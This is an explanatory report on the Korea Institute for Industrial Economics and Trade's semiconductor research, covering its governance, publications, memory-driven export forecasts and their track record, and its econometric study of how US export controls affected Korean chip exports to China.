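# KIET's reports on semiconductors, export controls and AI chip competition

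## What KIET is and what it publishes on chips

The Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade (KIET; in Korean, 산업연구원) is a government-funded research institute in Sejong, South Korea. Its economists study Korean industries, from steel and shipbuilding to batteries and defence, and advise the government on industrial policy. They also forecast exports, and semiconductors are a major factor in those forecasts. In November 2025, KIET predicted that the country's exports for the year would pass $700 billion for the first time, mainly because the artificial intelligence (AI) boom had increased demand for chips (The Korea Times, 2025).

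The government founded KIET in 1976. On Think Tanks' directory entry, *Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade*, gives the founding year as 1977, but KIET marked its fiftieth anniversary in March 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade Presents Future Directions*. The directory entry also lists 165 staff in 2019 and 56 in 2024. The drop is so steep that the two figures probably measure different things.

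KIET's purpose is to gather and study information on industry and technology quickly, contribute to national policymaking, and spread the results so that firms become more productive and more competitive abroad, according to *산업연구원 직무기술서(연구직-부연구위원)*, a recruitment notice for associate research fellows. Its researchers therefore write more for ministries and companies than for other economists, and the titles of many of their reports end in some version of "implications for Korean policy".

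### Funding, oversight and the choice of topics

KIET's legal position goes back to a 1998 bill from the government's Planning and Budget Commission (기획예산위원회), *정부출연연구기관 등의 설립·운영 및 육성에 관한 법률안*. The bill made the prime minister the sole supervisor of all government-funded research institutes, gave each institute legal personality, and created research councils to evaluate the institutes' research and management. The English text of the resulting Act, which the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2019) publishes, has articles on autonomous management, political neutrality, the approval of budgets and business plans, and the appraisal of institutes.

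The National Research Council for Economics, Humanities and Social Sciences (NRC) manages 26 institutes, including KIET. The prime minister appoints its chair, who can appoint and dismiss the institutes' executives. Lee Hanju, who had designed pledges for the president's election campaign, became chair in November 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Hanju, 'Mentor to Lee,' Appointed Chairman Overseeing 26 National Research Institutes* describes him as the president's mentor of 40 years. Lee told the institutes in his inaugural speech that they must produce tangible results in support of government policy, according to the same newspaper's *National Research Institutes Must Deliver Tangible Results to Scientifically Support Policy*. KIET's management therefore answers to people close to the government whose industrial policy its researchers assess, though this is not evidence that anyone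 has interfered with a chip forecast.

Funding also affects the choice of topics. The institutes use public funds for their own projects and also take on commissioned ones. In 2022 Kang Min-guk, a People Power Party lawmaker, obtained figures showing that the NRC institutes had completed about 1.1 of their own projects per researcher per year since 2017. Kum reports in *One Annual Project Per Researcher at Research Institutes* that most institutes said commissioned work, which they need to cover researchers' pay, left little time for publishing papers. The figures cover the whole group and do not show how much of KIET's income comes from commissions. A KIET study may have been the institute's own idea or a client's commission, so it is worth checking for a named client before treating the topic as KIET's choice.

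English readers easily confuse KIET with two sister institutes that the National Research Council lists beside it. The Korea Development Institute (KDI), founded in 1971, studies the economy as a whole, including growth, public finance and labour. KDI (2024) describes itself as the country's only comprehensive policy institute. The Korea Institute for International Economic Policy (KIEP), founded in 1989, studies international finance, trade policy and foreign economies. KIET focuses on industries, but its work overlaps with that of the other two on trade because it also studies trade strategy for individual sectors. KIET staff sometimes publish elsewhere. Kim Hanhin and Cho Jaehan of KIET published their 2024 statistical study of US export controls in KDI's journal, so a search of KIET's own series misses it, but RePEc's *Publications by members of Korea Institute for Industrial Economics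 and Trade* lists it.

### Regular and occasional publications

RePEc, a free index of economics research with a public website called IDEAS, is the easiest place to see how KIET's output is organized. Its *Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade (KIET)* page lists five series, which are Monthly Industrial Economics (the institute's monthly journal), the Industrial Economic Review, i-KIET Issues and Analysis, Research Papers and Occasional Papers. The outlooks and business surveys have no series of their own there, and their English versions appear in the Industrial Economic Review.

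| Publication | Rhythm | What it draws on | Chip example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual outlook | Every November | Trade and production figures, with forecasts for 13 industries | Semiconductors among the sectors leading growth in 2026 |
| Mid-year outlook | Every May | The same, brought up to date | Total exports for 2026 revised upward on AI demand for chips |
| Manufacturing business survey | Quarterly | Manufacturers' answers about business conditions | No English edition with chips in its title |
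| i-KIET Issues and Analysis | Irregular | Recent laws, official reports and events | US screening of outbound investment in China (2023) |
| Research Papers | Irregular | Comparisons of countries, firms and stages of production | Competitiveness at each stage of chipmaking (2022) |

KIET's two outlooks are best read together, because the second can overturn the first. In November 2025 KIET expected exports to fall by 0.5% in 2026. Six months later it expected them to reach $924.4 billion, roughly a third more than the earlier forecast implied, and raised its forecast of economic growth from 1.9% to 2.5%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KIET Forecasts Korea’s 2024 Exports at USD 924.4 Billion* (2026).

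Readers can also confuse KIET's forecasts for total exports with its forecasts for Korea's 13 main export industries. The Asia Business Daily's *KIET: 13 Major Export Industries to Fall 2.1%* (2025) reported a May 2025 forecast for the 13 industries alone. Within them, KIET expected exports to grow 4.7% in one group, which combined semiconductors with communications devices, displays, batteries and biohealth. The English summary of the next outlook, *Outlook for Korea's 13 Flagship Industries in 2026* (Kim, 2025), again groups chips with other "IT and emerging" industries. In a group figure, a poor year for batteries can mask a very good one for chips, or the reverse.

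Between outlooks, KIET follows the same industries in short trend notes, some of which Invest KOREA, the national investment promotion agency, reprints in English. The notes use official data from Statistics Korea, with exports from the previous month and production from the month before that. One note, for example, reports that display exports fell 9.2% in August and panel output rose 5.3% in July. The notes are useful for checking a forecast against what happened, but the export and production figures in a single entry cover different months.

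Semiconductors are a recurring theme in KIET's research, but it has no numbered series on them and no fixed schedule for publishing chip studies. The English lists for RePEc's Research Papers, the RePEc page for the Industrial Economic Review and the RePEc page for i-KIET Issues and Analysis together hold 11 distinct titles since 2021 that name semiconductors, chips or chip-design firms. Eight date from 2022 and 2023, when the US government was subsidising domestic chip factories and restricting sales to China. One dates from 2024 and one from 2026, but none from 2025, when AI demand pushed Korean exports to a record. This count slightly understates KIET's work on chips, since its broader papers on trade and China also cover them. Still, most of what an English reader could learn about KIET's view of chips in 2025 was in the outlooks.

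The catalogue numbers don't help in tracing KIET's work on chips. RePEc lists some 2023 papers twice under different numbers, including *China's Bid for Supremacy in Chips and Batteries*, and mixes six-digit and single-digit numbers in 2026. It is safer to cite a KIET paper by author and title.

### The chip authors

Three researchers have written most of this work. Kim Yang-paeng writes about the structure of the industry and the market. His 2022 paper examined each stage of the chip sector (design, materials and equipment, fabrication, packaging), and *Chips in Flux* (2023) assessed the outlook for the global market. Cho Eun-kyo writes about China. She covered its semiconductor strategy in 2022, the decoupling of American and Chinese supply chains in 2023, and China's changing AI and supply-chain strategy in 2026. Kyung Hee-kwon covers geopolitics, US policy and system semiconductors, the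 chips that process data instead of storing it.

A search under one spelling of Kyung's name misses part of his work, because RePEc lists him as both "Heekwon Kyung" and "Heewon Kyung". In 2021 a "Heekwon Kyung" and Jun Lee wrote on the US strategy for AI, and a few months later a "Heewon Kyung" and Jun Lee wrote a paper with two others on US chip and battery supply chains. No source says outright that these are the same man, but the overlap leaves little doubt. A 2026 interview, The Asia Business Daily's *Cracks Are Widening in the HBM Super-Boom*, uses three names on the same page for what is certainly one man: "Kyung Heekwon", "Kyunghee Kwon" and "Kwon Kyunghee". The other two researchers' names vary less, mostly in spacing and hyphens ("Yang Paeng Kim", "Yangpaeng Kim", "Eunkyo Cho").

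### Reading KIET in English

RePEc's entries give an abstract and a link to the full text on KIET's English website or on SSRN, a repository for working papers. A newcomer can start with KIET's *Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade 2025 Annual Report* (2026), which summarizes the year's research in English and describes what the staff are studying in 2026.

*Partners in Chips* (Choi, Kyung and Kim, 2026), the most recent of the chip papers, looks for areas where Korean and Japanese chip firms could work together. According to a notice in the abstract, Claude Opus 4.8, a large language model from the American company Anthropic, translated the Korean original into English, and professional editing and a review by the authors followed. The authors' review matters most, because they know what they meant and can catch a fluent sentence that gets the economics wrong. The abstract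 of Kim's industry outlook has no such notice, so it is unclear how KIET translated the outlook.

KIET's English lists include only a selection of its work, so a gap in them, like the one in 2025, does not prove that its researchers wrote nothing in Korean. News reports fill some of the gap but contain errors. The headline on the May 2026 forecast dated the $924.4 billion figure to 2024 instead of 2026. Translation can also obscure policy terms. In February 2026 KIET urged the government to move beyond a "super-gap strategy", in the words of The Asia Business Daily's *KIET: China Leads Korea in Robots, EVs, and Batteries*. The phrase is a literal translation of 초격차, a Korean business term for a lead so long that rivals give up the chase. Without that background the recommendation can sound like a technicality, but KIET was questioning an idea on which Korean chipmakers have long based their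 plans. Important numbers and recommendations should therefore be checked against the Korean original.

### Memory, HBM and system semiconductors

KIET's researchers divide chips into two families. Memory chips store data. The main kinds are DRAM, the fast working memory that loses its contents when the power goes off, and NAND flash, which keeps its contents without power. System semiconductors, or non-memory chips, process data or control machines. They include the processors in phones and AI servers. Choi and his co-authors write that Korea has built its chip industry around memory, and Japan around system semiconductors, materials and equipment. Korea therefore earns money from the AI boom chiefly by selling memory that goes next to other countries' processors.

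The memory in question is high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. An AI model consists of billions of numbers, its weights, and a processor has to fetch them from memory before it can calculate with them. Take a model whose weights fill 140 gigabytes and which uses all of them for each word it produces. If memory delivers 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) a second, each word takes at least 0.14 seconds, or about seven words a second for a single user. A processor with twice the arithmetic speed would gain nothing, because it would spend the extra time waiting. Memory that delivers 7 terabytes a second raises the limit to 50 words. (Operators soften the problem by answering many users with each pass through the weights, but they do not escape it.)

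Ordinary DRAM sits some distance from the processor and connects to it through relatively few wires. To make HBM, manufacturers stack thin DRAM chips, run vertical connections through the stack, and mount it beside the processor on an interposer, a base layer with very fine wiring. The short distance allows thousands of connections, which give HBM its bandwidth. This design also makes HBM harder to manufacture than ordinary DRAM.

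SK hynix and Samsung Electronics of Korea and Micron of the United States compete to supply HBM, and SK hynix has led. In the February 2026 interview, Kyung said that demand had outgrown what suppliers could make, and that the three might each hold about a third of the market by the end of the year. He said the shortage helps the followers because, with prices rising for every kind of DRAM, the low unit costs that come with large capacity matter less and buyers take what they can get. He expected the competition to depend on who first mass-produces each faster generation reliably. He thought Samsung might gain in the longer run, since newer HBM depends more on foundry work, the making of chips to other firms' designs, which Samsung does alongside memory.

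Kyung forecast that SK hynix, Samsung and Micron would each hold a third of the market in 2026, but he also noted that Micron's new factories in Idaho and New York would start up only in 2027 and 2028. Any jump to a third in 2026 would therefore have to come from plants Micron already had. It is easier to accept that Samsung and Micron are closing in on SK hynix than that they would catch up by that date. Korea's export total changes little whether SK hynix or Samsung wins an order, but it doesn't include sales from Micron's American factories.

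## How KIET forecasts chip exports from AI demand for memory

KIET published its outlook for 2027 on 23 November 2026, four days after Korea's exports for the year passed $1 trillion for the first time. It expects Korea's exports to rise 14.1%, from an estimated $1,156.6 billion in 2026 to $1,320.2 billion in 2027 (배, 2026, *산업연 “내년 수출 1조3000억달러…반도체, 전체의 절반 이상 51% 전망”*, Herald Business). Nearly all of the increase comes from chips, whose exports KIET expects to grow 29.9%.

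### The assumptions for 2027

KIET bases its chip forecast mainly on the assumption that technology companies will keep expanding their AI data centres and buying memory for them. It also assumes that Dubai crude oil will average $86.6 a barrel, 7.9% less than in 2026, and that a dollar will buy about 1,325 won. The oil price assumption depends on tensions in the Middle East easing after the start of the year.

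Oil prices have little effect on chip exports but a large effect on the rest of the export total. KIET expects the value of refined-oil exports to fall 10.8% because of lower prices, even though the volume recovers. The exchange rate affects Samsung's and SK hynix's earnings in won more than it affects the export total, which KIET counts in dollars.

KIET expects chip exports to grow 29.9%, and chip production to grow 19.9% as manufacturers add equipment for HBM, according to 황 (2026), in *내년 韓 경제 3.5% 성장 전망⋯반도체 수출 29.9% 증가*. The ten-point gap may not show how much prices will rise. The exchange rate may explain part of it, because KIET measured chip exports in dollars and chip production in won in its 2024 edition. The production figure also seems to include prices, since in mid-2026 KIET expected chip production to rise 103.9% that year, according to Kim (2026), in *The Outlook for Korea’s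 13 Flagship Industries in the Second Half*, and Korean factories could not have doubled their physical output in twelve months.

### From assumptions to a growth rate

The method is easiest to follow in KIET's *2025년 경제·산업 전망* (2024), the annual outlook published that November. KIET starts with the growth forecasts of the International Monetary Fund and the OECD, then sets its own figures for oil and the won. For each of 13 industries, it considers demand in the main export markets, unit prices, production abroad and capacity at home, along with current events such as the American election. It grades most of these factors with weather symbols, from umbrellas to suns.

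KIET forecast that chip exports would grow 8.5% in 2025. It expected demand to grow 10–20% in each of the three largest markets, China, Hong Kong and Vietnam, which took about two-thirds of Korea's chip exports. It gave two reasons for prices to rise: producers were still holding back output, and customers wanted more HBM and DDR5, a newer generation of ordinary DRAM. However, it noted that Chinese customers were switching to older types of chip from Chinese makers. For investment plans, it cited SK hynix's and Samsung's latest earnings calls.

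The section on exports gives the grades and the 8.5% figure but no formula for deriving the figure from the grades, so an outsider can check the reasons for the forecast but cannot recalculate it. KIET does use a formula elsewhere in the same volume, in a note on Donald Trump's proposed tariffs. The note estimates how far a tariff would shrink American imports of each product and how Korea's share of those imports would change, then adds the two effects. The industry forecasts look more like expert judgement in a fixed format.

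### How much of the growth comes from chips

KIET puts the chip share of exports at 24.4% in 2025, 44.5% in 2026 and 50.7% in 2027. With total exports of $1,320.2 billion in 2027, chip exports would be about $669 billion. KIET forecasts that chip exports will grow 29.9% that year, which implies about $515 billion in 2026. Chips therefore account for about $154 billion of the $164 billion increase in total exports from 2026 to 2027.

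All other exports grow from $641 billion to $651 billion, or 1.5%, which matches the figure 배 reports. The headline rounds the share to 51%, so the same calculation with that share gives slightly different results: $155 billion from chips and 1.3% growth for everything else.

The 1.5% is an average across industries with very different forecasts. KIET expects exports to grow 24.1% for ships and 11.5% for batteries, but to fall 1.3% for cars and 2.4% for home appliances. It expects exports from the 13 main industries to grow 17.8% to $1,147.3 billion, a gain of about $173 billion. That is more than the forecast gain in total exports, so exports from outside the 13 industries would have to fall by about $10 billion.

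The chip share also understates how much Korea depends on memory. KIET expects exports of communications and computing devices to grow 18.3%, mainly because companies want more solid-state drives, which store data on NAND flash. KIET counts these drives as devices rather than chips, although the same AI investment creates the demand for them.

### The two halves of 2027

KIET expects exports to grow 33.9% in the first half of 2027 and then fall 0.7% in the second. It attributes the fall to new chip factories around the world, which will start production and put pressure on memory prices, and to comparison with a very strong second half of 2026.

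KIET forecasts exports of $664.1 billion in the first half of 2027 and $656.1 billion in the second. Its growth rates imply exports of about $496 billion in the first half of 2026 and $661 billion in the second, so KIET expects exports to stay at roughly $660 billion per half-year for three half-years in a row. Korea had already achieved most of the 14.1% growth forecast for 2027 by the time KIET published the forecast. KIET is therefore mainly predicting that exports will hold their new level for another year.

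The timing of the price pressure is consistent with a forecast by the rating agency Moody's, which said in August 2026 that the chip upswing would probably stay strong until at least mid-2027 (Money Today, 2026). Whether exports can stay at their level after that depends on how much of the boom came from higher prices.

### Prices and quantities

KIET addressed this question on 27 November in a paper on whether the $1 trillion export era can last. Chips rose from 35.5% of exports in the first quarter of 2026 to 41.4% in the second, 46.4% in the third and 48.9% in October, according to 권 (2026), in *수출 1조달러 시대 열었지만…반도체 의존도 50% 육박*. The ten largest companies accounted for more than 60% of exports for the first time.

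Growth varied widely among chips. From January to September, DRAM exports rose 369% to $169.7 billion and NAND flash exports rose 321.1% to $19.2 billion, while system semiconductor exports rose only 13.1% to $40.6 billion. These growth rates imply that DRAM and system semiconductors each brought in about $36 billion in the same months of 2025. A year later, DRAM brought in more than four times as much as system semiconductors.

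KIET estimates that about half of the increase in exports came from higher unit prices, mainly the contract prices that memory makers agree with large customers. Total exports grew by about $447 billion in 2026, so if the estimate holds for the whole year, higher prices added more than $220 billion. Exports could lose that amount if prices fell back, even if factories kept their output steady.

Figures from KDI, the government's general economic institute, suggest that prices may have mattered even more. KDI (2026) expects export volume to grow 10.3% in 2026. If volume grew 10.3% while value grew 63.1%, prices must have risen about 48% and would account for roughly four-fifths of the gain. The comparison is rough because KDI covers total exports and KIET only goods. It also depends on how each institute treats better products. When a customer buys HBM in place of ordinary DRAM, one statistician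 may record a higher price and another a larger quantity. Still, KIET's estimate of "about half" looks cautious rather than alarming.

### KIET's forecasting record

KIET's researchers recognised early that AI would increase demand for chips, but they have had more trouble predicting when and by how much. Kim Yang-paeng wrote in *Chips in Flux* (2023) that there were few signs of a quick recovery from the slump at the time, but that AI, connected devices and self-driving cars would eventually make the market grow faster than ever. The long-run forecast has held up well, but the short-run view was soon out of date. Chip exports grew 50.7% in the first quarter of 2024, partly because the comparison was with a very weak 2023.

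KIET and its researchers underestimated chip exports in each of the four later forecasts below. The annual export figures used for comparison are calculated from KIET's totals and chip shares, and the 2026 figures still include an estimate for the last weeks of the year.

| Forecast | Chip exports: forecast | Chip exports: outcome | Total exports: forecast | Total exports: outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
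| June 2024, for the second half of 2024 | +26% | +41% in the third quarter, +40% in October | — | — |
| November 2024, for 2025 | +8.5% | More than +20% | $700.2bn | $709.3bn |
| November 2025, for 2026 | +4.7% | About +197% | $697.1bn | $1,156.6bn |
| May 2026, for 2026 | +101.9% | About +197% | $924.4bn | $1,156.6bn |

Kim Yang-paeng also made the June 2024 forecast, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Exports Increase 26% in Second Half of Year* (2024). KIET's forecast for total exports in 2025 was only about 1% too low because two errors partly cancelled out. Chip exports were roughly $20 billion higher than forecast, and other exports were more than $10 billion lower.

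KIET's forecast for 2026 was much further off. According to The Korea Times' *Korean economy forecast to grow 1.9% next year* (2025), KIET expected chip exports to grow modestly on demand for HBM and DDR5, and total exports to slip because 2025 had been a record year and world trade was slowing. KIET correctly predicted that AI would lead growth and that exports would become more concentrated in high-value technology. But chip exports nearly tripled, from about $173 billion to $515 billion, and total exports were 66% above the forecast.

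Chips account for nearly three-quarters of that error. The rest came from other exports, which grew about 20% when KIET had expected a small decline. Two things KIET had not foreseen probably explain much of this. The war between the United States and Iran raised oil prices, and therefore the value of fuel exports. AI demand also raised the price of solid-state drives.

The main problem was the price of memory. Factories take years to build, so when demand suddenly exceeds supply, customers compete for the existing output and prices can rise very fast. KIET's format is poorly suited to such a jump. The 2024 edition had four grades for price changes, from a large fall to a large rise, so rises of 30% and 300% would have received the same grade. If KIET used the same grades a year later, it could have been right about the direction of every factor and still have failed to forecast the boom.

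KIET's May 2026 forecast underestimated exports for the rest of the year, even though the boom was already visible in the data. Exports from 1 January to 20 May came to $359.1 billion, as The Asia Business Daily reported, or about $2.57 billion a day. KIET's revised total of $924.4 billion for the year left $565.3 billion for the remaining 225 days, or $2.51 billion a day. In effect, KIET expected exports to continue at about their average pace so far, although that pace was already rising. Its latest estimate implies about $3.54 billion a day for the same 225 days. By October exports were 93.7% higher than a year earlier, according to the Ministry of Finance and Economy's *Current Economic Situation, November 2026* (2026).

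The outlook for 2027 also keeps exports at about their latest level. This assumption was too low while prices were rising and would be too high if they fell. The four forecasts in the table all come from a period of recovery or boom, so they are no evidence that KIET would foresee a downturn.

Other forecasters also underestimated the boom. In January 2026 the Export-Import Bank of Korea, a state lender, expected chip exports to grow 11% to $188 billion, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korean Semiconductor Exports to Grow 11% This Year* (2026). KIET's May forecast is harder to excuse, because by the end of that month some forecasters already thought Korea's exports could reach $1 trillion within the year, as Financial News' *Korea's exports are set to reach the $1 trillion mark* (2026) reported.

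### Rival forecasts for 2027

Three other institutions published forecasts for 2027 within about three weeks of KIET's. They do not all measure the same thing.

| Forecaster | Exports in 2027 | Economic growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| KDI, 18 November | +8.1% by volume | 3.9% |
| KIET, 23 November | +14.1% to $1,320.2bn | 3.5% |
| Bank of Korea, 26 November: main forecast | — | 4.1% |
| Bank of Korea: three shocks at once | More than $1,000bn | 3.4% |
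| KITA, 6 December | +18.6% to $1,400bn | — |

The closest comparison is with the Korea International Trade Association (KITA), which also forecasts exports in dollars and expects about $80 billion more than KIET. Part of the gap comes from a higher starting point, since KITA's growth rate implies exports of about $1,180 billion in 2026, about $24 billion above KIET's estimate. The rest comes from different views of memory prices. According to The Korea Times' *KITA forecasts Korea's exports to reach $1.4 tril. in 2027* (2026), KITA expects the shortage to ease somewhat but prices to stay firm, whereas KIET expects new factories to put downward pressure on prices in the second half.

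KDI's 8.1% forecast leaves out price changes, so it is no more pessimistic than KIET's 14.1%. KDI has also revised its forecasts sharply. In August it expected export volumes to grow 5% and the economy 2.2% in 2027, according to The Korea Times' *KDI raises Korea's 2026 growth outlook to 3.2% amid AI boom* (2026). Three months later it forecast economic growth of 3.9% and attributed about two-thirds of that growth to chips.

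Much of KDI's revision comes from the way statisticians calculate growth. They weight each industry by its share of the economy in the previous year, at that year's prices. Computers, electronics and optical instruments, the group that includes chips, normally make up 8–9% of the Korean economy. KDI expects 22–23% for 2026, according to *KDI "내년 3.9% 성장, 3분의 2는 반도체"…긴축 유지·항구적 지출 신중 주문* (김, 2026). If the group's output grows 10%, it adds 0.9 percentage points to economic growth with a weight of 9%, but 2.2 points with a weight of 22%. The high prices of 2026 therefore raise measured growth in 2027 even if prices then stay the same.

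This is why KDI sees a shortfall in chip volumes as a bigger risk to economic growth in 2027 than a fall in prices. A fall in prices matters at least as much for KIET's export total, because each chip sold at a lower price brings in fewer dollars.

The Bank of Korea tested the effects of a fall in memory prices by combining three shocks: delays in AI investment, worse financing conditions and more supply from Chinese memory makers. Memory prices would then be 15% below the Bank's main forecast in 2027 and 51% below it in 2028, according to *한은 "반도체 복합 충격 와도 내년 3%대 성장·수출 1조달러"* (홍, 2026). Exports would still exceed $1 trillion in 2027 but fall to about $900 billion in 2028. Economic growth would be 2.1% in 2028 instead of 3.0%.

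If a similar fall left chip prices 15% below KIET's assumption throughout 2027, exports would be about $100 billion lower than KIET forecasts and would grow by 5.5% instead of 14.1%. The loss would be somewhat smaller if only memory prices fell. But KIET's 3.5% forecast for the whole economy is already cautious, as it is much closer to the Bank's result with all three shocks than to the Bank's main forecast.

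### AI spending and the suppliers of HBM

The forecasts all depend on how long American technology companies keep spending on AI. Kyung Hee-kwon, KIET's specialist on chips and geopolitics, said in his February 2026 interview with The Asia Business Daily that the United States treats AI as a means of deterrence, somewhat like nuclear weapons, and therefore feels it must invest whatever the cost or immediate results. If he is right, disappointing profits would not quickly end the boom.

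The Bank of Korea is less sure. It notes that companies are building data centres for customers and revenue they do not yet have, and that increasingly complex financing makes demand for memory depend on conditions in financial markets. Even if Washington wants the investment to continue, companies still need cash and credit to pay for it. The Bank's argument is stronger for a one-year forecast, because credit can tighten within months.

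Kyung expected a shortage to help Samsung and Micron in HBM. The later 369% rise in DRAM exports supports part of his reasoning, since it shows how severe the shortage became. The export figures cannot confirm his forecast of three roughly equal HBM suppliers by the end of 2026, because they do not separate HBM by manufacturer.

Kyung's three-company account also leaves out the Chinese firms that, according to the Bank, are entering the memory market because prices have kept rising despite growing supply. These firms could lower the price of ordinary DRAM without selling any HBM. Kyung expected Micron's new factory in Idaho to open in 2027, adding to supply in the same year that KIET expects new factories to start putting downward pressure on prices.

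## What KIET finds about US export controls on China

During Korea's chip boom, US rules have limited which chips Korean firms can sell to China and which machines they can install in their factories there. KIET researchers Kim Hanhin and Cho Jaehan have used customs data to estimate how much the rules reduced Korea's chip exports to China. Their colleagues who study China and trade policy have written more about whether the rules still constrain China.

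### How American rules reach chips made in Korea

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, gives controlled goods and technologies an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the ECCN, the destination, the buyer and the intended use.

Under its foreign direct product rule, BIS can also require licences for goods that never enter the United States if their makers used American technology or software. Samsung and SK hynix use American equipment, so BIS can restrict sales of memory chips from their Korean factories to Chinese customers. The rule dates from 1959, but Washington only recently began using it against ordinary commercial firms, as Kim and Cho (2024) explain in *The Impact of US Export Controls on Korean Semiconductor Exports*. In August 2020 BIS used it to stop Huawei, the Chinese telecoms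 company, from buying chips made with American technology anywhere in the world without a licence.

In October 2022 BIS extended the controls from named companies to the whole of China. It required licences for advanced AI processors and for the equipment that Chinese factories need to make advanced chips, including newer kinds of DRAM and NAND. It did not ban sales of ordinary memory chips to China. A year later it expanded the lists of controlled chips and equipment, and closed loopholes.

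BIS added HBM to its export controls in December 2024. It divides the bandwidth of an HBM stack by the stack's area, and requires a licence if the result is above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack of HBM3, a generation that entered production in 2022, delivers up to 819 gigabytes per second from roughly 110 square millimetres, or more than 7 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. The threshold therefore covers all the HBM that AI companies want, and the foreign direct product rule extends it to stacks from Korean factories. HBM already packaged with a processor follows the rules for that processor, so Korean memory can still reach China inside any AI chip that the US allows.

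### Korean factories in China and the rules of late 2026

Samsung makes NAND in Xi'an, and SK hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian. In *South Korea*, Triolo counts the two firms among those under the most pressure from the US-China chip contest because they have invested billions of dollars in Chinese plants.

The US at first exempted foreign-owned plants from the equipment rules. In 2025 the Commerce Department withdrew the exemption, calling it a "Biden-era loophole", and replaced it with annual licences that cap how much equipment suppliers can ship, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). These licences let the plants keep running, but the department has resisted requests to expand or upgrade them.

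SK hynix has tried to persuade the Commerce Department to let it fill empty factory space in Dalian with American tools. It argued that the extra production would help pay for two NAND plants in New York, on which its American subsidiary, Solidigm, planned to spend about $45 billion. Solidigm's executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times from late August, but in late October Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler still opposed sending more tools to China for expansion or upgrades. SK hynix also needed the Treasury to waive separate limits on investment in China, and the Treasury was waiting for Commerce.

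Solidigm gave up its option to lease the New York site in early December, according to *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites Reuters. Chinese analysts told the newspaper that the controls were cutting off funding for the factories Washington wants built in the US. The analysts may be overstating the link, because SK hynix had good reason to tie the two projects together while it was bargaining for licences, and the memory boom probably gave it other ways to raise money.

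Samsung and SK Hynix are increasing equipment spending through 2027 to upgrade existing lines at their Chinese NAND plants, according to Wang (2026) in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades as US tool risks*. The Thai newspaper bangkokbiznews (2026) reported in August that both firms are also quietly testing Chinese chipmaking equipment in case Washington restricts repairs as well as sales. The Chinese machines cost 20–30% less than Western ones.

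A BIS rule of November 2026 affects Samsung's foundry business. BIS already presumed that any logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or finer process was an advanced AI chip that needed a licence. A chip designer without American approval could avoid this if the foundry verified the chip itself or an approved packaging firm confirmed that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The new rule closes both routes to designers with headquarters or a parent company in China, Russia and other countries of concern, and to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that BIS wants to stop Chinese-owned shell companies from splitting a large AI design into smaller chips and ordering them from Korean or Taiwanese foundries. Six of the world's 24 approved packaging firms are Korean, including Samsung, and they could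 lose business from small Southeast Asian designers. The rule does not cover Korea's memory exports.

### How Kim and Cho estimated the effect

Kim and Cho used monthly customs records from January 2018 to March 2024, broken down by ten-digit Korean customs code and destination, which gave them about 6.4 million observations. They grouped Hong Kong with mainland China, which together took about 72% of Korea's memory exports in 2022.

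Customs codes and ECCNs sort goods differently, so the researchers first had to match them. They read the American rules, listed the ECCNs whose controls BIS had tightened, and looked up the corresponding customs codes on Yestrade, a portal run by Korea's industry ministry. Yestrade had no match for 3A090, which covers advanced AI processors, or 4A090, which covers computers that contain them, so the researchers used the related ECCNs that BIS lists beside each one. The resulting group is so broad that 91% of Korea's memory exports to China, by value, count as controlled.

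They then estimated a gravity equation. Economists use the name because early versions predicted trade from the size of two economies and the distance between them, much as Newton's law predicts the pull between two bodies. In logarithms, exports *y* of product *p* to country *j* in month *t* are:

$$\ln y_{jpt} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 I^{2020}_{jpt} + \beta_2 I^{2022}_{jpt} + \beta_3 I^{2023}_{jpt} + \eta_{jp} + \eta_{jt} + \eta_{pt} + \varepsilon_{jpt}$$

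- Each *I* equals 1 for a controlled chip going to China or Hong Kong after September 2020, October 2022 or October 2023, and 0 otherwise. The matching β measures how exports of those chips changed.
- η*jp* captures the usual level of trade in one product with one country.
- η*jt* captures anything that changes a country's purchases of all Korean goods in one month, such as a lockdown in China.
- η*pt* captures anything that changes exports of one product to every country in one month, such as a worldwide fall in DRAM prices.
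- β0 is a constant, and ε is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

A coefficient β corresponds to a percentage change of exp(β) − 1. These are the results for October 2022:

| Chip type | Coefficient | Change in exports to China and Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| All semiconductors | −0.147 | −14% |
| Memory | −0.385 | −32% |
| Other discrete components | −0.258 | −23% |
| Parts for discrete components | −0.427 | −35% |
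| System semiconductors | +0.159 | Not statistically significant |

Discrete components are devices with a single function. "Other" here means all of them except transistors and diodes, which Kim and Cho tested separately. They found no significant change for those two types, integrated circuit parts or silicon wafers. They report falls of 26% for other discrete components and 43% for their parts, but those are the raw coefficients, and the formula in the paper's footnote gives 23% and 35%.

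The fall in memory trade came almost entirely from a 35% drop in unit prices, while quantities barely changed. Kim and Cho conclude that Korean firms switched to cheaper kinds of memory to avoid the controls. The price and quantity estimates use only about 2.4 million of the observations, so they cover less of the trade than the main result.

By the same measure, Korea's memory exports to China had risen 33% after September 2020. Kim and Cho define each indicator *I* to stay at 1 once it switches on, so the 2022 fall is measured from that higher level. Together, the two changes leave memory exports only about 9% lower than before September 2020, relative to other trade.

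### The controls or the memory slump

Memory prices were already collapsing when BIS announced the October 2022 rules. Kim and Cho do not discuss the slump, but their equation accounts for part of its effect. If DRAM prices halved everywhere, η*pt* would capture the fall, and the estimated effect of the controls would not include it.

The equation cannot control for a slump that hit China harder than other markets, or separate types of memory that share a customs code. AI companies outside China began buying much more HBM in 2023, which would have raised the average price of memory going to other destinations. China's relative price would then have dropped even if Korean firms had kept sending the same chips there.

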